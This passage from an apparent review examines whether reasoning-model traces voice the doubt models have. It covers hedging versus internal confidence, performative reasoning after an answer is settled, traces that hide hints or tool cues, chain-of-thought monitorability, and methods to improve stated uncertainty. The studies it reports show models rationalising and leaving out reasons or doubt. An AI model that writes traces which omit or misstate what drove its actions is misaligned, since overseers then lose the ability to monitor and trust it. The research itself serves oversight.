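The two main models were QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-R1-8B here). Their scores on five datasets ran from 0.65 to 0.79, which the paper describes as moderate. But a model could reach such scores even if its words had nothing to do with its confidence. If $D$ and $C$ were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap would be 1/3 and the score 0.67. If they were instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the average gap would be 1/6 and the score 0.83. A model that sounded exactly 0.75 sure at every step would score 0.875 if its confidence were spread evenly between 0.5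 and 1.

The paper doesn't report a chance score for its own data, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 0.65 to 0.79 reflects a real link between words and confidence. With sampling as the estimator, the two models averaged 0.66 and 0.67, about what random numbers spread over the whole scale would give. Showing whether words and confidence rise and fall together would require a correlation.

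### More hesitation after reasoning training

The same study gives the clearest evidence that a model can learn to hesitate without becoming less confident. The researchers compared two instruction-tuned models with versions trained further on SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of two million DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces on mathematics and science. They tested the models on graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA and problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Each cell in the table gives the value for the instruction-tuned model, then for the reasoning version.

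| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Recurrent score | Token-probability score | Median tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 800 → 7,300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 1,300 → 9,900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 800 → 8,100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 900 → 9,600 |

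Llama-3.1-8B sounded far less sure on SuperGPQA after the training, yet both internal measures rose slightly. Its faithfulness under the recurrent score fell from 0.821 to 0.529. The model probably learned to imitate the frequent hesitation and self-correction in DeepSeek-R1's traces. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less clear because its token-probability score also fell, by about 0.09. But its decisiveness fell by 0.22 to 0.38, so most of the added caution was not matched by a drop in that score.

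Some of the drop may not reflect doubt. The scoring model's instructions included the example "Are you open to changing your view?", followed by another question, with a decisiveness of 0.011. A trace that contains questions or lists options will therefore score low even when it expresses no uncertainty. The scoring model's ratings also matched human ratings more closely on short answers (a correlation of 0.88) than on longer passages (0.63).

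Different training can have the opposite effect. DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-8B started from the same base model, but Qwen3-8B's reasoning training came from its own developer. Qwen3-8B sounded much less sure than DeepSeek-R1-8B, even though its token-probability confidence was higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, its faithfulness by that measure was 0.546, compared with 0.785 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. So how much a model hesitates depends heavily on how its developer trained it, even when the base model is the same.

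Across the study, traces understated the confidence found by the internal measures more often than they overstated it. Confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% of cases under the recurrent score and 54% under the token-probability score. With sampling, the two directions were almost equally common, at 46% and 45%. By contrast, models almost never hedged in the short answers that Yona, Aharoni and Geva studied. An operator used to overconfident answers could mistake routine hesitation in a reasoning trace for real doubt.

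### Three estimates of the same trace

The correlation between decisive wording and confidence depended on how confidence was estimated. Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with the token-probability score but only 0.104 with the sampling-based estimate. Across individual steps, the correlations were 0.445 for the token-probability score, 0.210 for the recurrent score and 0.163 for the sampling-based estimate.

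The high correlation for token probabilities (0.631) may come partly from the language itself. Many different words could follow "maybe" or "wait", so the probabilities spread out even if the model would reach the same answer with any of them. The Yale researchers likewise explain that this score follows the surface form of the text. The correlation could then mean only that hesitant passages are hard to predict word by word, not that the model doubts its answer.

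The same stated doubt can appear to match a model's internal confidence fairly well or poorly, depending on how that confidence is estimated. In one example, QwQ-32B had to judge whether a sentence from a legal opinion overruled an earlier decision. It wrote in its trace that it was uncertain because it lacked details of the earlier case, then correctly answered no. The trace had an average decisiveness of 0.565. Estimates of the model's internal confidence were 0.676 from token probabilities, 0.726 from the recurrent score and 0.880 from sampling, which gave faithfulness scores of 0.870, 0.747 and 0.615.

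In another example, two models read a story and had to say where a character would look for a logbook that someone else had moved. QwQ-32B chose the wrong place in three steps, with a sampling confidence of 1.000, while DeepSeek-R1-8B chose the right place in 147 steps, with a sampling confidence of 0.535. Sampling from the middle of a trace measures whether the model would take the same next step again, and a model can repeat a simple mistake consistently. If a trace contains hesitation while sampling confidence is high, the hesitation may be the better guide.

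### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Boppana and colleagues studied what they call performative reasoning, in which a trace goes on weighing the options after the model has in effect chosen one. To detect it, they gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B multiple-choice questions and predicted the final answer at each step of the trace in three ways. They trained an attention probe on the hidden states, forced the model to answer immediately, and used another language model as a text monitor. The monitor read only the trace so far and could reply that it did not yet point to any answer. When the probe predicts the final answer long before the monitor can, the hidden states contain a commitment that a reader cannot yet see in the trace.

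The gap was large on MMLU-Redux, which tests general knowledge. The probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues fitted curves to the accuracies and measured the difference in how fast the probe's and the monitor's rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even its reasoning on hard questions was partly performative.

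Easy questions produce more of this because they mostly require recall. A large model can often retrieve the answer while reading the question. It still writes a long trace because its training mainly rewards a correct final answer and gives it little reason to be brief or to announce an early conclusion. Hard science questions require intermediate results that the model has to work out in the text. Which questions are easy also depends on the model. When smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output answered the same general-knowledge questions, the gap between probe and monitor was smaller in the first half of the trace, and the probe for the smallest model started near chance.

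One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model first wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. Much of this writing makes little difference to the result. Ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux once the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

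The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor, which was instructed to make no prediction rather than guess too early. A model that has nearly settled on an answer can also still have good reason to check it. On a question about the output of a line of Python code, DeepSeek-R1 first favored an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model considered how Python 3 treats the same line, then corrected itself, and the probe's reading changed too. An operator who dismissed further reasoning as theater once the probe reached 90% would have accepted the wrong answer.

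### How often hesitation comes from a confident model

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether the hesitation was performative. They had a language model mark the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization. They then picked out the 215 of 522 general-knowledge traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout.

In these confident traces, the marked moments occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step. They were more than twice as common, at 0.045 per step, in the other 307 traces, where the probe's confidence had been lower at some point. Most were reconsiderations, such as "but wait". Outright backtracking was rare in both groups (0.001 and 0.003 per step).

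An operator who sees such a moment needs to know how likely it is to come from a confident trace. This depends on the rates and on how common confident traces are. If all traces have the same number of steps, the share is

$$\frac{215 \times 0.020}{215 \times 0.020 + 307 \times 0.045} = \frac{4.3}{18.1} \approx 0.24$$

About 24% of the marked moments would then come from traces in which the probe's confidence reading stayed high throughout, so a rule that paused the model at every marked moment would interrupt a confident model about a quarter of the time. The less confident traces contain 59% of all steps and 76% of steps with a marked moment. Hesitation is therefore evidence that a step comes from a less confident trace, but it raises that probability by only 17 percentage points.

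Assuming that all traces were equally long probably makes hesitation look like a worse sign of uncertainty than it is. The overall rate was 0.038 per step, which is consistent with the two separate rates only if the confident traces, 41% of the total, contributed about 28% of the steps. They must therefore have been shorter on average, which lowers their share of the marked moments to about 15%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.053 in 124 confident traces and 0.096 in the other 390. The confident traces' share is about 15% if lengths were equal and 10% after the same adjustment.

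These figures support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. They also don't directly measure errors.

The position of a "wait" would be more useful than a count over the whole trace if it marked where the model's confidence shifted. Boppana and colleagues looked for cases in which the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% from one step to the next, and checked whether the model expressed hesitation within ten steps. On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as in stretches without one. GPT-OSS-120B reconsidered after 59% of the shifts, compared with 35% of the other stretches. But on the science questions, the pattern disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS-120B. In some settings, the hesitation came before the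 shift. The results also changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of the shift, so an operator can't reliably use a "wait" to locate where in the trace the doubt arose.

### Counting hedges against checks

A trace in which the model says "maybe" six times and then verifies its answer is different from one in which it leaves the doubt unresolved. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, built a score on this difference. It counts the hedging phrases $h$ and the checking phrases $v$ in a trace and computes

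$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v + 1}$$

which they call the hedge-to-verify ratio. Six hedges and two checks give a ratio of 2, six hedges and five checks give 1, and a trace without hedges always gets 0.

Models hedge in different words, so the method needs a separate list of phrases for each model. The list can be built without knowing which answers were right. Pandey and colleagues first had four language models suggest words people use when they are unsure and words people use when they test an answer. They kept the words most of the models agreed on, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "probably" for hedging and "check", "recheck" and "reassess" for checking. Then they collected common phrases from 90 traces by the model in question and used text embeddings, which represent meanings as vectors, to sort the phrases by whether they were closer in meaning to the hedging or the checking words.

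The full score adds the model's stated confidence $V$:

$$s = z(-\text{HVR}) + z(V)$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations a value is above the model's average. Suppose the model's ratio averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and its stated confidence averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A trace with a ratio of 2 and a stated confidence of 0.95 gets −0.5 for containing more hedging than average and +1 for its above-average stated confidence. Its score is 0.5, so it passes a threshold of 0.

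Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. They compared the signals with correctness, not with an internal measure of confidence.

| Signal | Responses needed | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio and stated confidence (the full score) | 1 | 0.790 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 1 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 1 | 0.745 |
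| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 1 | 0.696 |

The full score clearly beat semantic entropy, but its lead over the combination of trace length and stated confidence was small enough to be due to chance. Once an operator has the stated confidence, counting words may therefore add little to measuring trace length. However, the ratio alone did better than length alone, which suggests that the choice of words carries some information that length doesn't.

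Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25%) contained no hedging, and 96.1% of those led to right answers. The models were right about 80% of the time overall, and about 75% of the time when the trace contained at least one hedge. Stopping every response that contained a hedge would catch about 95% of the errors, but it would also stop three quarters of all responses. Operators therefore have good reason to let unhedged answers through, but little reason to stop an answer because of a single "maybe".

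Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 wrong answers from traces without hedges and found only 8 real errors, which would raise accuracy to 99.4%. They attributed the rest to faulty answer keys, grading problems and ambiguous questions. But they did not re-examine the wrong answers from traces with hedges, and some of those would presumably have turned out to be right too. The original 96.1% is therefore the fairer figure for comparing the two groups.

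Among traces with at least one hedge, the number of hedges still helps predict whether the answer is right. The ratio alone had an AUROC of 0.698 on these traces, and the full score had 0.757. A rule that accepted every trace without hedges and applied a threshold of 0 on the full score to the rest let through 71% of the answers, and 89.7% of these were right.

For the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pandey and colleagues could see only the providers' summaries of the reasoning. This weakens the method because a summary can omit or rephrase hedges. Only 7 of the 775 Gemini summaries had no hedges, so the rule of accepting such traces was almost useless for that model. The score would also be less reliable if a developer trained a model to avoid words of doubt, or if the model wrote "let me verify" without verifying anything.

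### Measuring where a trace is heading

Words of doubt aren't the only thing that software can read from a trace. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, measured how close the reasoning comes to each possible answer in meaning. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions without the answer options and sampled four traces for each. They cut the traces into overlapping windows of 30 words, turned the windows and the options into embeddings, and measured the distance $D_j$ between the next-to-last window and option $j$, averaged over the four traces. The confidence in option $j$ is then

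$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\beta D_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta D_k}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant fitted on questions with known answers. It came out negative, so the nearer an option is, the more likely it is to be right. With $\beta = -25$ and distances of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40, the nearest option gets a confidence of 0.69.

This score had AUROCs of 0.821 and 0.753 for the two models on medical examination questions, and 0.710 and 0.750 on GPQA-Diamond. Removing the effect of trace length changed the results by at most 0.008, so length does not explain them. The full score of Pandey and colleagues reached 0.787 on GPQA-Diamond with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two studies' results are only roughly comparable, because the model saw the answer options in one study but not in the other, and the trajectory score predicts whether the nearest option is right.

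The result depended on the window's position in the trace. In the last window on GPQA-Diamond, the usual result reversed, and the nearer options were less likely to be right. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues explain that by then the model is restating the answer it has chosen, whether or not it is correct. An operator who reads only the end of a trace would be relying on the part where confidence is least informative.

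The trajectory score, combined with other signals at four samples per question, had a median AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the vote share among eight samples. One of those other signals depends on a judge model that checks whether a second model's suggestions include the correct answer, so an operator who doesn't know the correct answer apparently couldn't compute it. A separate test, which is easier to apply in practice, kept the majority answer but based its confidence on the trajectory instead of the vote share. This raised the median AUROC by 0.060. Stated confidence added information beyond the other signals in only 6 of 18 settings.

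The trajectory score tended to be higher when the correct answer appeared in none of the sampled traces than when it appeared in some but the method picked another. Vote shares had the same problem, while stated confidence was closer to neutral. This matters for agents because if an agent never considers that the backup folder might hold the only copy of something, all its traces will go straight to "duplicates" and look confident. The method also needs a list of possible answers from outside the trace. When Boubnovski Martell and colleagues took the reference points from the model's own text instead, the AUROC fell to between 0.32 and 0.48, below chance.

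### A model's own habits as the baseline

The Yale study suggests that hesitation is largely a learned style, while the other studies on hesitation find that it predicts wavering confidence and wrong answers. Both can be true because training can raise the number of hedges in all of a model's traces while the model still writes more of them when it is unsure than when it is sure.

In the data from Boppana and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B reconsidered or changed course 0.053 times per step in traces where the probe was confident throughout, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 0.045 times per step in traces where the probe was not. Within each model, more hesitation went with less confidence, but an operator who applied one hesitation threshold to both models would stop GPT-OSS-120B's confident traces more readily than DeepSeek-R1's less confident ones. In tests by Pandey and colleagues, the share of traces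 without any hedges ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their score therefore compares each trace with the average for the same model, and an operator would have to measure that average again whenever the developer retrained the model.

The studies also define doubt differently. Boppana and colleagues count "let me reconsider" as a moment of hesitation, and the Yale scoring model probably scores it as a less decisive step. Pandey and colleagues count closely related words such as "reassess" as checking, which lowers their measure of doubt. These definitions may explain some of the difference between the results.

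Comparing a trace with the model's own average does not resolve the difficulty that Kadavath and colleagues raised about probes. These studies compare traces on different questions, so a high hedge count may indicate a hard question rather than a wrong answer. An agent might hesitate over every deletion, which would make its average across all tasks the wrong baseline. If it normally writes ten hedges before deleting a folder, the operator would learn very little from ten hedges about the old backups, but thirty would be a reason to look.

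## What unfaithful reasoning traces imply for expressed doubt

Counting hedges in a trace helps an operator only if the model writes down the doubts it has. Suppose an agent deletes a backup folder after a short trace that calls the files duplicates and contains no "maybe". The agent may have based its decision on something the trace leaves out, such as a remark in an old email, and may have been less sure than the trace suggests. Researchers have often tested whether traces leave out reasons, but rarely whether they leave out doubt, so most conclusions about missing doubt are inferences from the work on reasons.

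A trace is unfaithful when it omits or misstates what produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two forms. In post-hoc reasoning, the model constructs steps to justify an answer it had already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. Nobody can observe everything that caused an answer, so experimenters usually change one thing, see whether the answer changes, and then read the trace.

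### Hints that traces leave out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put biased examples into prompts and found that models such as GPT-3.5 followed the bias while giving other reasons for their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models. When asked which culture was once called the temple-mound builders, the model normally answered Mississippian, which is correct, but it switched to Hohokam when the prompt added that a Stanford professor preferred that answer. In one trace, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit and then deferred to the professor. In another, it simply asserted that the Hohokam were associated with the mounds.

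When DeepSeek-R1 switched its answer to the professor's choice, it described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but no reasoning training. Some of the switches where the models didn't mention this influence may have had nothing to do with the professor, since models changed 1% to 5% of their answers even without a hint, compared with roughly 10% to 30% with one.

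In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test with 12 open models and 10,276 answers that had switched to a hinted option. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. The share was 79.4% when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

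The results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much these rates depend on the test:

| Test | Share of switched answers whose trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2025), six kinds of hint, as Young reports | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans, black square marking an option | 25% |
| Chua and Evans, user asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% |
| Young, five kinds of hint, one language model as judge | 74.8% |
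| Young, same traces, keyword rules and then a panel of judges | 94.8% |

Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit than theirs, which may explain part of the difference for DeepSeek-R1. But the last two rows of the table use the same traces, so their 20-point difference comes from grading alone. An operator can't learn from any of these figures what share of its reasons a model normally leaves out.

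An operator who reads only the final reply may see far fewer acknowledgments. In a rough keyword count, Young found them in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and in none of its final replies. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) added wrong hints to 100 medical questions. Claude 4.1 Opus acknowledged the hint in 51 cases, while ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Claude gave the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged the hint, so a reader couldn't use the acknowledgment to tell which answers to distrust.

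### Reasons that arrive through a tool

Agents get much of their information from tools instead of from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and measured how often the model tailored its answer without recording the decision in its trace:

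$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

UAR is the unverbalized adoption rate, CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those answers whose trace records a decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the preference, the UAR is 0.1 when 80% of their traces record the decision and 0.4 when 20% do.

The UAR was higher for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models. The VCR was lower for tool results, by amounts ranging from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tool results and user messages.

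Gema and colleagues wrote the tool calls themselves, and the task they tested, adapting to a user's politics, differs from judging what a folder contains. But evidence that the folder holds the only copy of a database would also reach the agent through a tool, probably as a raw file listing.

Traces also omit influences that researchers did not deliberately introduce. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used an automated search that varied details of the input in three decision tasks, including hiring. It found that gender, race and the formality of the writing affected the models' decisions but were not mentioned in their reasoning.

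### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits a hint may only be incomplete, since a few sentences can't contain everything a large network computes. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of traces did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. Yet many of these traces passed other tests of faithfulness, such as whether the answer changed when dots replaced the reasoning.

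With 16 traces sampled for each question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's hint was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares.

Sampling more traces does little to help someone who reads only one. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$, but a person reading a single trace would see no mention of it 87% of the time. An operator deciding whether to allow one deletion also reads only one trace, and the missing reason matters whether the trace is unfaithful or only incomplete.

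### Answers that do not depend on the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning short and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On easy science questions, which the model got 96% right with or without reasoning, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer can still describe it accurately, but the model would give the same answer if the reasoning were inaccurate. Boppana and colleagues found that newer models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, as did *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026).

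Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B on questions it had answered correctly. The mistakes led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so its answers depended more on the written reasoning when the questions were harder for it.

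Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to difficulty, but the kind of mistake also seems to matter. On multistep arithmetic from the hard set, misleading statements led to a wrong answer in roughly a fifth of cases, and altered numbers in 64.5%.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a stronger dependence for OpenAI's o4-mini. Removing a step changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. One of these tasks was classifying text as positive or negative, where guessing would be right half the time. Yet when the model was given only one step of its reasoning, it recovered its original answer at most 2% of the time. A rate so far below chance suggests that the model often gave no usable answer to the altered prompts, which may also have inflated the 74% to 88% range.

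### Contradictions on ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints or editing traces. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering no to both is contradictory. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model's errors matched its general leaning towards yes or no on similar questions.

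By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04%. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the two wordings might lead a model to recall different facts, though they consider rationalization more likely.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it said no in 198 of 200 attempts and correctly cited the hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also said no in 126 of 200 attempts (63%). In one of those 126 traces, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Repeated sampling would have shown considerable uncertainty, but in that trace the model listed five numbered points and concluded with an unqualified no.

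### From missing reasons to missing doubt

Experimenters can add or remove a hint, but they can only estimate a model's internal uncertainty. A model might report its confidence accurately while omitting its reasons, or give its reasons accurately without mentioning that it was guessing. DeepSeek-R1's 39% rate of acknowledging hints in one test therefore doesn't show how often it leaves its doubts unwritten.

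Some of the experiments suggest that reasoning traces can omit doubt as well as reasons. In the question about the temple-mound builders, the trace that omitted the professor also omitted any sign that Mississippian might be the better answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer for lack of information when given 1,024 reasoning tokens, but invented reasons for yes or no when given 64,000. On hard mathematics problems, models presented speculative answers as if they had proved them, using steps that the same models judged illogical when asked separately. These cases show missing doubt more directly than the hint experiments do, but they don't show how common it is.

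In Jia and Mu's results, Gemma-2-9B could similarly disregard a written step without noting that anything was wrong with it. When given a planted mistake in a grade-school problem, the model usually reached the right answer anyway, but only 1.6% of its continuations explicitly corrected the mistake. Which corrections counted as explicit depended heavily on the judge's instructions, although across all the tasks human raters counted fewer explicit corrections than the main judge did. Ignoring someone else's mistake is also different from being unsure of one's own answer.

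*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where the model's belief was weak. If this holds more generally, traces are least reliable when the model's belief is weak, which is when an operator would most want them to show doubt.

A model's stored confidence can affect its later output without appearing in the trace, because the model also draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens when it writes. Kumaran and colleagues changed a later confidence rating by altering one of these states while leaving the text alone. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore overstates the case for expecting models to write their doubts down. It claims that internal doubt can influence later reasoning only after the model has put it into words, so a model that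 needs its doubt to correct itself would have to voice it.

Researchers could measure how often traces omit doubt by making a model less certain, for example by removing a document that supports its answer. They would need to confirm with internal measures and accuracy that the model had become less certain, then count the traces that express no doubt. They would also need to know how often the same model expresses doubt when it is certain, because some models do so routinely. To be useful to operators, the test would have to cover an agent's actions as well as its answers to questions.

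The forecasting study that removed news articles came close to this design, but the researchers measured changes in the reasoning as a whole, not in the doubt it expressed.

Scoring doubt separately looks feasible. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), a classifier for sentences that doubt the preceding reasoning correctly labeled 93.75% of 400 test sentences. However, the researchers generated the 200 doubtful sentences from only ten originals, so doubt in real traces may be harder to score.

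### When the reasoning has to be written down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a reason to expect fewer omissions on hard tasks. While a model computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass must therefore go partly through the text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a tendency to think out loud, which is less dependable. Both Lanham and colleagues and Jia and Mu observed that written reasoning has more influence when tasks are harder, which fits this argument.

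But a trace can be necessary for an answer and still omit important information from the prompt, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out. An agent comparing two hundred files might have to write down which ones match, but it could finish without writing that it was unsure whether the list was complete. A model may also become unsure without any written reasoning, since probes in the forecasting study predicted errors fairly well before the model had written anything.

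An agent can delete a folder with a short command, without any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Their argument would apply if the agent became unsure during a long comparison that it had to write down, for example because a file turned out to have no match. It gives little reason to expect the agent to write "maybe" when it is unsure about a folder's name and deletes the folder in a single step.

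The remaining factor is how readily the model voices doubt. Training that rewards how a trace looks can make traces less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning its traces are less useful for detecting misbehavior.

### How much to infer from doubt and from silence

How much an operator can learn from a trace depends on how often the agent voices doubt when it is unsure and when it is sure. Suppose the agent is unsure on 100 of 1,000 steps. It voices doubt on 40 of those 100 steps and on 45 of the 900 where it is sure. On steps with voiced doubt, the chance that the agent is unsure rises from 10% to 47% (40 of 85), while on steps without it the chance falls only to about 7% (60 of 915).

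Other rates can reverse this asymmetry. In the data from Pandey and colleagues, the absence of hedges was more informative about an answer than a single hedge, because the models hedged in most of their traces on exam questions. But an agent may write only a line or two on a routine step, so a lack of hedges is normal even if the agent is unsure.

Even a perfectly faithful trace would contain no doubt if the agent was sure but wrong. The operator has little basis for treating the absence of stated doubt as confidence without a record of how often this agent voices doubt before mistakes on similar steps.

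Voiced doubt can be useful even if it doesn't reflect the model's internal state, because it may identify something to check. If the agent writes before an irreversible deletion that the folder might hold the only copy of a customer database, it's worth looking for another copy, even if the model wrote the sentence out of habit. If the trace contains no doubt, the operator still doesn't know whether another copy exists. A bare "wait" is less useful than a specific doubt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that such words begin sentences about as often after a model has settled on its answer as before.

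## Prompting and training models to state the doubt they have

If a model doesn't state its doubt, a developer can change the prompt or train the model further. Some of these methods bring stated doubt closer to the model's internal uncertainty, and others to the chance that the answer is wrong.

Training a model to report its internal uncertainty can produce different answers from training it to report how likely it is to be correct. Suppose the agent says in nine of ten samples that the old backup folder holds duplicates, but when its samples agreed that strongly about other folders, it was right only 60% of the time. It should learn to state 90% under the first kind of training and 60% under the second. The operator would rather have the 60% figure, but a developer can train for it only on questions that someone can grade. Training for the 90% figure requires only the model's own samples,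 so a developer could in principle do it on decisions without an answer key.

### Prompts that ask for doubt

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten datasets and estimated internal confidence from 20 extra samples per question. The models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt did not mention uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset.

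MetaFaith adds a system instruction written by another language model. The most successful version describes the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning a good sense of its own certainty, and gives examples of hedges. It raised average faithfulness by up to 0.24 over a plain request to express uncertainty and left accuracy largely intact. Human raters preferred its answers to those from the plain request 83% of the time.

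Liu and colleagues also tried the instruction on questions about obscure subjects, without the metacognitive description. The ranges cover instructions written by two models.

| Model | Plain request | Hedge examples only | Hedge examples and metacognitive description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
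| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The metacognitive description helped every model, but the hedge examples alone produced about half to four fifths of the gain, so much of the improvement may come from giving the model words for expressing doubt.

A model can also raise its score by hedging every answer equally, which gives no information about which answers it doubts. A model that always sounds certain gets the baseline score of 0.5. One that calls every answer "possible", with a decisiveness of 0.5, gets 0.75, because its average distance from the internal confidence is only 0.25. No score in the table is higher than 0.75, so the scores alone don't show that the models hedged the right answers.

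Methods aimed at correctness did not reliably improve faithfulness. Temperature scaling raised the faithfulness score in 8 of 16 tests. Two other methods lowered it from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29, far below the score a model would get by always expressing certainty. This suggests that these methods either reversed the relation between words and internal confidence or changed what the score measured.

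In the Yale study of reasoning traces, metacognitive prompts did not bring the same gains for models that write long traces.

### Teaching hedges from the model's own samples

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method of Eikema and colleagues, trains the model to hedge in proportion to how far its samples agree. Take the ten samples about the backup folder from earlier, of which six said duplicates, three said the only copy of a customer database, and one said temporary logs. The method has four steps:

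1. Sample several answers to each question, ten in the experiments.
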